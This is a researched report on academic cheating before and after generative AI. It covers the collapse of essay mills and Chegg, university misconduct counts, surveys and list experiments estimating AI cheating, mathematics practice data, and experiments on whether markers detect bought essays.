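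Students may feel less moral discomfort about using AI, because it involves no payment and no stranger. A rise in cheating after 2022 would therefore not prove that price had been the restraint, since moral discomfort could have fallen at the same time. To separate the two, researchers would need to ask students about whole pieces of work and partial help separately, and whether they think each is wrong. If many more students than before hand in whole assignments done by someone or something else, and still call it wrong, then the price and trouble of buying work had been holding them back. If that share stays at a few per cent and all the growth is in uses that students consider fair, then moral restraint still works, but students' idea of what counts as cheating has changed.

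An experiment would be better. Lecturers could give a clear written ban on AI to a random half of the classes in a course and leave the usual vague wording in the rest, without checking any more strictly in either. The clear ban should reduce AI use a good deal if students are mainly following their consciences, but only a little if they are mainly weighing the gains against the risks. Price changes are harder to use as a test. A university that buys a strong model for all its students cuts the price to zero overnight, but many of them will also take the purchase as permission.

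## What happened to the paid industry after ChatGPT?

Two British specialists predicted in March 2023 that AI would take standard work from paid writers. In Times Higher Education's *Essay mills ‘under threat from rise of ChatGPT’* (2023), Thomas Lancaster, who helped coin the term "contract cheating", said that run-of-the-mill essays "just won't have a market". He thought sellers would need to set themselves apart, perhaps by proving that a person had written the essay, and that some students might pay more for such proof. Michael Draper, a law professor who helped draft England's ban on essay mills, was more cautious because he had seen ChatGPT write essays that were "badly wrong". He expected sellers to use AI themselves and to offer to revise or fact-check first drafts. Lancaster agreed, and thought copy-editing would be the big growth business.

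Nobody has counted how many essays students still buy, so testing these forecasts requires indirect evidence. The most useful evidence is about sellers, because writers' incomes and website traffic can be measured even when universities don't catch the students who cheat.

### The writers

In September 2026 The New York Times published an investigation of the essay trade in Nairobi. Researchers estimated that at the peak, early this decade, at least 40,000 people in the city were paid to do other people's coursework, according to The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*. The industry has since shrunk to almost nothing.

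One of the writers, Teresios Bundi, moved to Nairobi from a farming village in 2011. His first assignment, two pages about the health benefits of an unfamiliar fruit, took three hours and paid $7. He thinks he wrote more than 2,500 essays over twelve years, sometimes three in a day. He also started a business that charged $40 to $70 a paper. Its writers were students, who worked between classes in a house he rented near their university and furnished with desks and mattresses. The work paid him at least five times what he could have earned in public health, the subject of his degree. He probably stopped around 2023, when students were switching to ChatGPT, and he now works for a German development organisation.

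The figure of 40,000 is an estimate for an informal, unregistered trade, and "almost nothing" is a journalist's summary rather than a second count. Still, miscounting is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

One writer, who gave only her first name, told the Times that business is as good as ever. She drafts with AI and rewrites by hand. Her business could be good even if the industry has collapsed, because drafting with AI lets a writer fill more orders in a day, and a much smaller market could still keep a few such writers busy. Reporters looking for people still in the trade will also tend to find those who are doing well.

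### The customers

Chegg lost most of its subscribers over the same period. The figures below come from *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc* (2026), in which the Federal Court of Australia penalised the company for breaking the country's ban on cheating services.

| Chegg | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers worldwide | 8.1 million | 2.87 million | −65% |
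| Revenue worldwide | US$728.8 million | US$330.1 million | −55% |
| Subscribers in Australia | 117,216 | 33,140 (early 2026) | −72% |
| Revenue in Australia | US$8.8 million | US$2.2 million | −75% |

Investors were even more pessimistic. According to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Did AI Kill the Contract Cheater?* (2026), Chegg's shares reached US$113.51 during the pandemic and were worth 69 cents in February 2026, a few months after the company cut 45% of its staff. Kane Murdoch, who heads the misconduct office at Macquarie University in Sydney, said "Chegg is dead," but that is premature because the company has nearly three million subscribers.

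Chegg's decline is hard to interpret because the company had honest customers as well as cheats. A student who wants to understand a worked solution can ask a chatbot to explain each step and answer follow-up questions, so Chegg would probably have lost many subscribers to AI even if none of them had ever cheated. The court figures can't be split between the two groups.

Essay mills are a cleaner test, and some evidence about them comes from Spain. *Contract Cheating Websites In Spain (2019–2024)*, by Comas Forgas, Vallespir Adillón and colleagues, tracked visits to 44 sites. Visits from unpaid search results surged during the pandemic and declined from 2023, as students took up AI. Fewer visitors came through advertisements, but those who did engaged more with the sites, as one would expect of people ready to buy.

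This evidence has limits. An earlier conference abstract from the same project, *Contract Cheating Websites in Spain* (2025), covered 63 sites over the same years and reported a rise in search visits between 2021 and 2023 with no fall afterwards, so the decline may have been late or uneven. Unpaid search supplied only 53% of traffic in that larger group, so a count of search visits misses nearly half of the traffic, including regular customers who type in the address, and doesn't show how many visitors bought anything.

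The Spanish sites were still advertising well over a year after ChatGPT's release. Comas-Forgas and colleagues collected 643 advertisements for the 40 sites they found in 2024 and 2025. Sellers wouldn't keep paying for advertisements if nobody was buying.

### The cases universities found

The University of New South Wales (UNSW), in Sydney, proved 261 cases of contract cheating in 2022 and 232 in 2023, according to its *Student conduct and complaints annual report 2023* (2024). The university wrote that the predicted end of contract cheating had "not come to fruition". The count fell to 132 in 2024. The university put the drop at 43%, according to *UNSW's rising academic misconduct* in the student publication Noise at UNSW.

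Over the same year, recorded cases of unauthorised AI use at UNSW rose from 166 to 530. Most of this increase may come from a change in recording, so the two changes together may not mean that students moved from paid writers to chatbots. In 2023 the university recorded only the serious AI cases that its schools sent to a central office, not those that the schools dealt with themselves. UNSW (2025) reported that schools handled two-thirds of the proven AI cases in 2024 as low-level plagiarism. If that proportion applies to all 530, about 177 were serious, only about 7% more than in 2023. The fall in contract cheating doesn't have this problem, since the university counted those cases centrally in both years.

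Other universities' figures differ widely. The Deakin counts for 2021 and 2022 come from Noise at UNSW, and the later ones come from Deakin's *Student Academic Integrity 2024 Annual Report*. The University of Sydney's count comes from City Hub's *Sydney University Revokes 13 Degrees Amid Contract Cheating Surge*, and the Scottish figures come from the University of Aberdeen's *Discipline Paper (Reporting Data (2024 25))*.

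| Contract cheating cases | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW (proven) | – | 261 | 232 | 132 |
| Deakin (detected) | 232 | 514 | 969 | 1,179 |
| Sydney (reported) | – | under 470 | 940 | – |
| Aberdeen (academic year starting) | 6 | 12 | 1 | 2 |

At Deakin University, in the Australian state of Victoria, contract cheating cases with no recorded AI use fell by about a fifth from 2023 to 2024, even though total contract cheating cases rose from 969 to 1,179. In 2024, 427 of the cases also involved misuse of generative AI, leaving 752 with no recorded AI use. In 2023 the university detected only 27 AI breaches of any kind, so at least 942 of that year's contract cheating cases had no recorded AI use.

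Even that fall may not be real. Deakin University's *2023 Student Academic Integrity public report* explains that students who admitted a breach could accept a standard penalty without saying anything more, so the university may have missed AI use in many of the 2023 cases. Deakin also attributes the growing total to new detection technology. Its numbers are therefore consistent with a rise, a fall or no change in how much work students bought from people.

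The Aberdeen figures fit displacement better, since contract cheating almost vanished while AI plagiarism cases rose from 21 to 69 between 2023/24 and 2024/25. But Aberdeen had only a dozen contract cheating cases in the peak year, too few to establish a trend. Breaches of all kinds fell at the University of Sydney in 2024, but the university's *Academic integrity* page says its integrity office suspects staff are missing some cases and not reporting others.

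Another weakness of all these counts is that they date a case by when the university dealt with it rather than when the student cheated. In 2023, UNSW investigated 199 students whom its schools suspected of contract cheating in a single course or assessment, and found that 78 had done it more than once. One complaint about an advertisement led investigators to a graduate who had cheated in all six courses of a programme, and the university revoked the degree. A university working through old cases like this could still be reporting many of them years after students had stopped buying assignments.

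### Other explanations

The most serious rival explanation is the return to campus, since AI arrived just as universities were moving teaching and exams back there. Phillip Dawson, who researches assessment at Deakin, told The Sydney Morning Herald that Chegg's share price fell first as institutions went back to face-to-face teaching and again as AI spread. ChatGPT can't have caused the first fall. The return to campus was also still under way after 2022. In 2023, UNSW proved 133 cases of students communicating with others during exams, many of them in online exams.

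But the end of remote teaching doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. If it did, the trade should have shrunk only to about its 2019 size. Nairobi's writers had plenty of work long before the pandemic, and nearly all of it has gone. UNSW had 232 contract cheating cases in 2023, which was 38% above the pre-pandemic level, so that level was about 168. In 2024 it had 132, roughly a fifth below the pre-pandemic level, although the university says it had become better at catching contract cheating in the meantime.

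Google's AI summaries, which appear above the search results, may have reduced visits to Chegg, which has sued Google over them. The complaint is plausible, even though a company in trouble has an interest in blaming someone else, because a student who reads the answer to a homework question on the search page has no reason to click through. Summaries are a poor explanation for what happened to essay mills, since a few sentences can't replace a 2,000-word essay. They also came too late to explain why visits to the Spanish sites were falling from 2023, because Google didn't roll them out widely until May 2024, starting in the United States. A student who reads an AI summary instead of a Chegg answer has still replaced a paid human expert with AI, although she didn't choose to use a chatbot.

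Another possibility is that students kept buying essays while investigators turned their attention to AI. At UNSW, the central office's AI caseload seems to have grown by only about ten cases, which would not have kept its staff from pursuing a hundred contract cheating cases. The university's schools more than doubled their reporting of low-level plagiarism and poor scholarship in the same year, so markers hadn't become less vigilant in general. But they may have stopped thinking of ghost-writers. A marker who suspects that an essay came from a chatbot has little reason to ask whether the student or a paid writer typed the prompt, so a bought essay that the writer produced with AI could easily be recorded as an AI case.

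This last problem affects every university's figures, and I don't see how the published counts could correct for it. It doesn't affect the evidence from Nairobi or Chegg, which involved no investigators. AI has probably taken most of the market for standard written work, and the end of remote teaching explains part of the decline at Chegg and in the case counts. How much each contributed to the decline is unclear.

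### What sellers do now

Draper's forecast that sellers would use AI came true within a year. UNSW found that contract cheating services were using AI to deliver work almost instantly and charging extra for the speed. In some cases, students didn't know that the service they had paid for relied heavily on AI. The customers charged extra were paying more for work they could have generated themselves, whereas Lancaster had imagined that customers might pay more for proof of human authorship. The university also had reason to believe that sellers were using AI translation to reach new markets.

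Sellers have also become pushier. Universities told The Sydney Morning Herald that contract cheating companies were sneaking into lectures, joining students' group chats and posing as professors in emails. When a student hands over a login so that a seller can submit an assignment, the seller can also collect classmates' email addresses from the university's learning platform. UNSW describes one service that used addresses collected this way to email everyone in a course in the coordinator's name.

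Some evidence supports the previous section's prediction that sellers would hold on longest to work that needs a person. Dawson says that some students still outsource an entire degree, and that courses taught face to face require "a warm body in the room". He also thinks there is still a market for bespoke work, which costs more and may involve a personal relationship with the writer. In 2023 UNSW proved six cases of impersonation in exams and, for the first time, caught people sitting supervised exams by remote control. In one computer lab, an invigilator noticed that a student's typing didn't match what was appearing on the screen. Someone elsewhere was controlling the mouse and keyboard and answering the questions. These examples don't establish a trend, and AI may eventually do some of this work too.

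Draper's worry about accuracy is less warranted now. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in August 2026 that AI could answer almost any written assignment in its undergraduate curriculum, according to The Next Web. Students no longer need to pay a person for competent answers to most coursework.

### Humanizers

Some students will pay for help hiding where the answer came from. A humanizer is a person or program that rewrites AI text so that it passes as human writing, and most of the essay work left in Nairobi is humanizing. Writers who used to research and draft papers now edit ones produced by a model, because universities run software that estimates whether a text is AI-written. This is close to the copy-editing business that Lancaster expected, but he called it a growth industry, and in Nairobi it employs only a small part of the old workforce.

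Software competes with these editors. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) reports that large technology companies and start-ups use social media to promote tools that help students fool teachers and AI detectors. The Nairobi writer whose business is doing well avoids such tools and prefers to do the rewriting herself. She says that students get caught when they have no writing experience, though she has a financial interest in saying so.

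Humanizing is worth much less to a student than a whole essay was, because it only reduces the risk of getting caught. In the last section's invented example, the expected penalty for an AI essay was £50. If a humanizer halved the risk, the student would gain £25 and should pay no more than that, a tenth of the essay mill's price. A humanizing business would therefore need about ten times as many customers as an essay mill to take in the same money. It could find them, since far more students use AI than ever bought essays, but a program can serve them all without hiring anyone in Nairobi.

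Paying a human editor also exposes the student to blackmail again. If nobody accuses her, she can't tell whether the rewriting worked or the marker would never have suspected her anyway. If the assessment rules forbid this kind of help, she has committed contract cheating as well as AI cheating.

Transcription, another online trade in Kenya, suggests how long the editing work might last. Frida Mwangi began transcribing recordings in 2015, and from 2017 she got less work as software took over. Employers told her to run the audio through AI and correct the result. This was slower than typing it herself, because the software got medical terms wrong, but her wages fell anyway and eventually the job disappeared. Essay humanizers are also paid to correct a machine's output, but demand for their work depends on universities' use of AI detectors as well as on the quality of AI. If universities stopped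 using detectors, students would have much less reason to pay for rewriting, even if the models' prose never improved.

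## How much cheating is done with AI, and has cheating as a whole increased?

Using AI, using it against the rules and getting caught are three different things, but news reports often quote a figure for one as if it described another. In Britain, nearly every undergraduate now uses AI for assessed work. About one in eight has pasted AI text straight into an assignment, which may or may not have been against the rules. Far fewer have had a case proven against them.

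### Using AI at all

The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, has surveyed undergraduates about AI three times. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reported that the share using it for assessments had risen from 53% to 88% in a year. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reported 94% among 1,054 full-time students in December 2025. The most common uses were getting a concept explained (61%) and summarising an article (49%), which few lecturers would object to. Some courses now require students to use AI, so the 94% may include students who used it only because they were told to.

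American figures are lower and less consistent. The Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that just over half of teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork. CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help* reports that one in ten used them for all or most of their schoolwork and 45% for none of it. But College Board's *High School Student Use of AI Is Surging* puts the figure at 84% for high-school students. Part of the gap may be because Pew asked about chatbots and College Board asked about generative AI tools in general.

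Some students may hide even ordinary use. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) is an interview with the economist Alex Imas, who found that about 60% of American undergraduates said they used AI, while their answers about their peers implied nearly 90%. Imas thinks the truth is much closer to 90%. He showed both figures to a separate group of people, who mostly thought the gap existed because students don't want to admit to using AI. The 90% figure and this explanation are both guesses about other people, which was also a weakness of the Australian estimates of bought work. Still, almost all British students now admit to using AI, which makes his figure believable.

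### Using it against the rules

Researchers can't check the rules of every assignment, so the British surveys measured how many students had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work. The share was 3% in 2024, 8% in 2025 and 12% in the latest survey. A larger share, 25%, had edited AI text before including it, which fits the prediction that partial use would become the common form.

The 12% isn't a cheating rate, because it includes some students who had permission and leaves out those who used AI for an outline or a calculation when the rules forbade it. It also counts a student who pasted in one sentence the same as one who generated every essay.

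The largest study to measure cheating itself appeared in Science in May 2026. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American research universities in spring 2024. According to Kapoor, who interviewed him for the university, at least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it. About two-thirds of respondents used AI, so that is roughly 6% of all respondents. The share who had cheated with AI was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov said he couldn't tell whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.

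He called the numbers conservative, because students had to recognise that what they did was not allowed. Two biologists at Arizona State University made a more specific criticism in *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The survey asked whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own work, knowing it might not be allowed. A student who gets the answer to a multiple-choice question from a chatbot could truthfully say no. Only 5% of biology students said yes, and the two biologists suspect this is because large biology courses rely on questions with one correct answer. They also point out that the data were two years old when published and were collected before AI models became good at reasoning.

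Chirikov's team used an indirect method of questioning to make it easier for students to answer honestly. One such method is the list experiment. Suppose half the students see four harmless statements, such as "I have missed a lecture", and the other half see the same four plus "I have used AI to cheat". Each student reports only how many statements are true of them. If the average is 2.0 in the first group and 2.25 in the second, about 25% of students have used AI to cheat, though no individual student has admitted it.

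In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) tried this method on nearly 1,400 undergraduates in Vietnam in May 2023. The list revealed almost three times as many cheats as direct questions did, according to The Cheat Sheet's *Research*. That is close to the 2.46-fold increase that the honesty incentive produced for ghost-written work in Australia. In *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks*, Reiter, Joerling and colleagues (2025) estimated unauthorised AI use in examinations from a survey of 498 students at a large European university. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), the two studies found that 20% to 34% of students had used AI to cheat, though possibly only once.

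List experiments protect students but give less precise estimates. If 1,400 students were split evenly into two groups and their counts had a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. But other evidence also suggests that direct questions miss a lot. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study that examined the coursework of 70 undergraduates. A fifth of them relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course, and more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it.

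Students' opinions of each other are a poor measure of how many cheat. The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports that Pew didn't ask teenagers whether they had used chatbots to write their own essays, but that nearly 60% said students at their school used chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often. Thirty students can give that answer because of the same well-known cheat. AI companies have better information about what students ask for, and Anthropic published an analysis of students' conversations with its models in 2025. But a conversation rarely shows what the lecturer allowed, so the companies can't count cheating either.

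| What researchers counted | Who, and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of generative AI for assessed work (Stephenson and Armstrong) | British undergraduates, December 2025 | 94% |
| AI text edited, then included (Stephenson and Armstrong) | The same | 25% |
| AI text included directly (Stephenson and Armstrong) | The same | 12% |
| Cheating with AI, asked indirectly (Kapoor) | American undergraduates who used AI, spring 2024 | At least 9% |
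| Cheating with AI, asked indirectly (two studies, in Rismanchian and colleagues) | Students in Vietnam and at one European university | 20–34% |
| Belief that schoolmates often cheat with AI (The New York Times) | American teenagers, autumn 2025 | Nearly 60% |

### Getting caught

In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, 63% of teachers said that students had got into trouble over AI in the 2023–24 school year, up from 48% a year earlier (Education Week, 2024). These are percentages of teachers, so one accusation in the year is enough for a teacher to be counted, whether or not the student was guilty.

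Universities' case counts depend heavily on how hard they look for cheating and what they record, as at UNSW, and the counts are much lower than the survey figures imply. UNSW had 530 cases in 2024. If 6% of students cheated with AI, as in the American survey, a university of fewer than 9,000 students would have that many cheats, and UNSW is several times that size.

The share of British students who said that the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI fell from 53% in 2025 to 42% in the latest survey. Some honest students still worry about being accused. One told Stephenson and Armstrong about the anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays in case they looked like AI, even when they hadn't used it.

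### The same act under different rules

These figures differ partly because people define "cheating" differently. Chirikov told Kapoor that some lecturers allow AI throughout a course, exams included, and others ban it completely. He also said that students who use a grammar tool may be one click away from having AI rewrite the whole piece. In Kappan, an American education magazine, the researchers Victor Lee, Denise Pope and Sarah Miles quote a high-school student who solves a maths problem, checks the answer with AI, tries again if it is wrong and reads the AI's solution only when really lost. Some teachers would encourage this, and others would call it cheating, particularly on graded homework. Students taking the same course with different teachers may face different rules.

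A cheating rate can therefore change when no student does anything differently. Suppose that a quarter of the students in a course edit AI text into their essays. If the lecturer allows this, none of them is cheating. If the lecturer bans it and they all carry on, 25% of the course is cheating. If the ban instead reduces the share to 15%, AI use has fallen, but cheating has risen from zero to 15%. Students asked about "cheating" would then report more of it than before the ban, while students asked about particular acts, such as editing AI text into an essay, would report less.

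Among British students, 36% agree that their university encourages them to use AI, and a similar share disagree. The share who think it acceptable to put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 15% in the latest survey, so slightly more students now approve of it than have done it. Students may therefore still be avoiding what they think is wrong, but with a looser idea of what that includes. Or they may have started pasting in AI text first and found reasons to approve of it afterwards.

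Çelik (2026), in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, objects to any division of AI use into permitted use and cheating. He argues that for people writing in a second language, it is a question of learning. That may be the better question for a teacher, but someone counting cases of misconduct still has to define which uses count as cheating.

### A decade of mathematics problems

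Records of students' behaviour avoid many of these problems. The best come from ALEKS, an online mathematics program that more than four million students use each year. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million attempts at problems between 2015 and 2025, from fifth grade (about age ten) to college algebra.

The researchers compared two types of problem. A word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. A graph problem is much harder to hand over to a chatbot, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. One of the researchers sorted 100 random problems by hand. A language model's sorting matched the researcher's on 86% of them, and the team then used the model to sort the rest.

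If students had merely become faster, lazier or worse at mathematics, both types should have changed. The researchers therefore estimated how the gap between them moved after ChatGPT's release:

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (word problem × quarters since ChatGPT)

The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect accounts for changes that affect all topics at once, such as an update to the program. β is the extra change per quarter in time spent on word problems. For college students it was −0.0284, or about 2.8% less time each quarter, which compounds to 26.9% less over eleven quarters.

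| Change in word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Study time, fifth grade | No detectable change |
| Study time, middle school | −9.0% |
| Study time, high school | −31.3% |
| Study time, college | −26.9% |
| Response time, unsupervised placement test | −11.6% |
| Response time, supervised placement test | About zero |
| Odds of a correct answer, supervised placement test | −25% |
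| Odds of a correct answer, unsupervised placement test | +85% |

Before ChatGPT, high-school and college students had been getting slightly slower on word problems compared with graph problems, so the fall doesn't continue an older trend.

The lower half of the table comes from a separate test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision at a testing centre, and others take it at home. Across 12.2 million responses, students at home got faster on word problems after ChatGPT was released, but supervised students did not. If students had become more efficient, both groups should have got faster.

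To measure what students had learned, the researchers used an extra question, one in every thirty, that the test assigns at random, because the program picks most questions to suit the student, which would distort the comparison. Under supervision, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students used to answer correctly, a fall of that size would bring the share down to about 53%. At home, the odds rose by 85%. It's hard to explain without outside help why students would get worse at word problems when supervised and better at home.

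The result on learning is the least secure. It is based on 6,698 supervised answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 44% drop in the odds to a 2% drop. The study-time data and the placement test also cover different students, so nobody has shown that a particular student skipped the practice and then failed the question. A randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which Rismanchian and colleagues cite, makes the connection more plausible. Among its roughly 1,000 high-school students, those who practised with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice and 17% worse in an exam without it.

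Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth used to be an intern there. Because the company sells mathematics practice, it might want to report that chatbots are bad for learning, but it has less reason to publicize that students are getting around its product.

None of this directly measures cheating. The study-time data come from practice, where using a chatbot may be legitimate, and the researchers never saw anyone use AI. The unsupervised placement test comes closer, because a college can't tell which mathematics course suits a student if a chatbot answered the questions.

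### A decade of student reports

*Positive & Polished*, a University of Warwick study of 4,820 student reports (17 million words) submitted over ten years, found that the writing became more formal and more positive after 2022, with a wider vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite reports from before its release, the tone and style shifted in much the same way.

Use of words associated with AI, such as "delve" and "intricate", rose sharply until 2024 and then fell sharply in 2025. The researchers suggest that students were trying to make their writing look less AI-generated. Some of the drop could also come from newer models, which may use these words less often.

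Grades and examiners' comments didn't change. The researchers infer from this that markers still reward reasoning and argument more than polish. That is reassuring if students did the reasoning themselves, but the analysis can't show whether they did. Markers who expect a certain spread of grades could also miss a general improvement. In separate work on grade inflation, however, Chirikov argues that AI use on assignments can raise grades across a whole course relative to what students know.

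The Warwick analysis is good evidence that AI has influenced student writing in general. It can't show how much of that influence came from students breaking rules, because a report would sound more formal whether the student had AI correct the grammar or write the whole thing.

### The surveys that found no rise

The best evidence against a surge in cheating comes from American high schools. Challenge Success, a non-profit affiliated with Stanford University, had surveyed students for years before ChatGPT. Its questionnaires ask about particular acts, such as copying homework, and avoid the word "cheating". Pope told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that for years 60% to 70% of students had admitted to at least one such act in the month before the survey, and that the figure stayed about the same or fell slightly in 2023. In Kappan, she and her colleagues report that the share who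 had copied or paraphrased a few sentences without credit was 21% to 30% in 2019, depending on the type of school, and 25% to 31% in 2023.

In *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,354 students at six schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release and again concluded that AI had not changed the pattern of cheating. About one in ten students in the Challenge Success surveys from 2023 to 2025 reported having AI write a whole paper. Lee, Pope and Miles think that a similar share handed in copied or bought papers long before ChatGPT.

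The most informative result may be a small shift in how students cheat, reported in Challenge Success' *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026), which compares surveys from early 2024 to late 2025. Most kinds of cheating stayed level, but students worked together less often when told to work alone, and copied less homework from each other. Unauthorised use of AI rose slightly. The samples ranged from about 6,500 to 22,500 students and may not have come from the same schools, so changes this small could be accidental. But the pattern is what we would expect if students were getting help from chatbots instead of friends.

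### Can both be true?

Timing explains some of the conflict. The change in the mathematics data built up gradually. The model implies that by the middle of 2023 high-school students had cut their time on word problems by less than 10%, so there was little for a survey that year to detect. The model puts the fall at nearly a fifth by the time of the follow-up, but the surveys still didn't show much.

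A better explanation is that the number of people who cheat is a poor measure of how much they cheat. If two-thirds of students already broke some rule every month, AI could let the same students skip far more work without changing that figure. The questions about how often students cheat should pick up some of this, but only if students recognise that what they are doing is unauthorised. A student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a practice set may not consider it cheating.

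Copying from chatbots instead of classmates could also explain part of the mathematics result, since a student who made that switch would work faster but be no less honest than before. It explains the placement test less well. If the same students had only changed where they got their answers, the supervised results shouldn't have got worse, and the results at home shouldn't have improved so much unless chatbots are far more accurate than classmates, which they may well be.

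So the surveys and the mathematics data are compatible. The share of American high-school students who cheat has probably changed little, while the amount of unsupervised work that students don't do themselves has grown. It is uncertain how much of that growth is against the rules.

Cheating had more room to increase at universities. Before ChatGPT, only about 2% of the Australian students in Bretag and colleagues' survey had obtained an assignment to submit. By spring 2024, roughly 6% of the American undergraduates in Chirikov's survey had submitted AI content as their own, knowing that it might not be allowed. The comparison is loose, because the countries differ and a single AI-written discussion post would count towards the 6%. A better test would be to repeat a pre-2022 university survey at the same institutions, with the same questions about specific acts, and add separate questions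 about how much of their last assignment students did themselves and what the rules allowed.

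## How often was bought work caught?

A university can count a case of contract cheating only after a marker suspects the work, someone reports it, and the evidence convinces whoever decides the case. Researchers have tested the first step by buying assignments and giving them to markers. The markers usually spotted about half of the bought work or more when they knew some was included, but none of it when they didn't know.

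### Markers who didn't know

Lisa Lines, a historian at UNSW, posed as a student and bought 26 history essays from 13 websites, half at undergraduate level and half at master's level. They cost between A$166 and A$713, according to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016). Three academics graded them, believing that real students had written them and that the exercise was a check on consistency. Eleven of the undergraduate essays and seven of the master's essays passed, and one at each level got a high distinction. Turnitin flagged three essays. None of the graders suspected that the essays had been bought.

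The essays did contain clues. In Capstone Editing's *Universities Fail to Deal with the Newest Form of Plagiarism*, Lines wrote that 24 of the 26 had errors in their references. Some contained nonsensical sentences because the writer had swapped words using a thesaurus, and some still had blank prompts for the student's details on the title page. But honest students make mistakes like these too, and Lines argued that a professor with 200 papers to grade in three days will blame them on carelessness.

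Medway and colleagues bought two essays, and the ten lecturers who graded them didn't notice anything either. In both experiments, though, the researchers asked only for grades, and the graders had never met the supposed students. A lecturer who knew the student might have been more likely to notice.

### Markers who knew

Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018), in *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, gave seven experienced markers the same 20 psychology assignments, six of which were bought, and asked them to look for contract cheating. The markers flagged 62% of the bought work and 4% of the honest work. Because there were so few markers, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from 46% to 76%.

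A warning matters because a marker who is only grading takes off a few marks for a strange reference and moves on, while one looking for bought work asks how the reference got there. A warning can also simply make markers more suspicious, and a marker who flagged 62% of all essays at random would catch 62% of the bought ones. The low false positive rate shows that these markers could tell bought essays from students' own work.

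The effect of the warning is less certain. UTS's *Assessment security and AI part 3* (2020), a guide for staff at the University of Technology Sydney, attributes a 60% increase in accuracy to looking for contract cheating. The pilot can't show that increase because it had no unwarned group. The comparison with zero comes from other experiments, which used different essays, subjects and markers.

Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018) was a larger study, with 15 markers in psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology. Each judged 20 assignments, again including six bought ones, then attended a three-hour workshop and judged 20 more. At the workshop, markers from the same course argued over four assignments that many of them had misjudged, learned after each one whether it was bought, and listed warning signs.

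| Experiment | Markers | Knew to look? | Bought work flagged | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essays | 3 | No | None | – |
| Branding essays | 10 | No | None | – |
| Psychology pilot | 7 | Yes | 62% | 4% |
| Four subjects, before the workshop | 15 | Yes | 58% | 17% |
| Four subjects, after the workshop | 15 | Yes | 82% | 13% |

The workshop seems to have improved the markers' judgment, since they caught more bought work without flagging more honest work. But every marker attended it, so the improvement could also have come from practice or from an easier second batch. Results varied a lot between subjects. The marketing markers went from catching a third of the bought work to catching all of it with no false alarms, but there were only two of them.

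The false positives are more worrying. Before the workshop, 41% of the assignments that markers flagged were honest, and afterwards 27% were. Some of these may in fact have been bought, because the researchers relied on students' word that the work they volunteered was their own, but students who had cheated had good reason not to volunteer.

Four former admissions officers did much worse on an American television programme. In Deakin University's *Don't believe Good Morning America*, Dawson describes how the programme gave them five application essays, one of them bought, and none of them picked it out. This is very weak evidence that detection is impossible, because if each officer had chosen an essay at random, all four would have missed the bought one about 41% of the time.

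Dawson and Sutherland-Smith decided not to publish their markers' warning signs, partly because essay mills could use them to improve their product. But a 2018 tip sheet from Deakin University, where both worked, lists a few. Bought assignments often lacked tables and figures, or left out theorists covered in the course. When one assignment asked for psychological theory on development, the sellers used medical theory instead. These are an outsider's mistakes, so a marker has to know the course to spot them.

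### Does it sound like the same student?

Outside experiments, lecturers mostly became suspicious because they knew the student. In *Contract cheating: a survey of Australian university staff*, Harper, Bretag and colleagues (2018) questioned 1,147 teaching staff at the same eight universities where they surveyed students. Of the staff who had suspected that someone else wrote an assignment, 71% said they became suspicious because they knew the student's academic ability, and 62% mentioned the student's language ability. Lecturers rarely know their students this well in large classes, and they can't use what they know when marking is anonymous.

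Authorship comparison does something similar with software. The program measures habits in a student's earlier assignments that writers rarely think about, such as sentence length, punctuation, range of vocabulary, spelling conventions and how often common words like "of" and "but" appear. It then checks whether a new assignment fits the pattern. A simple way to score one feature is

z = (new value − student's average) ÷ standard deviation of the student's earlier values

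Suppose a student's four earlier essays averaged 18, 19, 20 and 21 words a sentence, for a mean of 19.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.3. A new essay averaging 26 words a sentence is about 5 standard deviations above the mean, far outside the student's usual range. A real program combines many such features, because any one of them can change for an innocent reason.

A mismatch shows only that the new work is unlike the old. The student may have improved, paid a proofreader or written a lab report after a series of essays. Four essays are also too few to show how much a student's style normally varies. A student who has used the same ghost-writer from the start will look consistent, so a match doesn't prove honesty.

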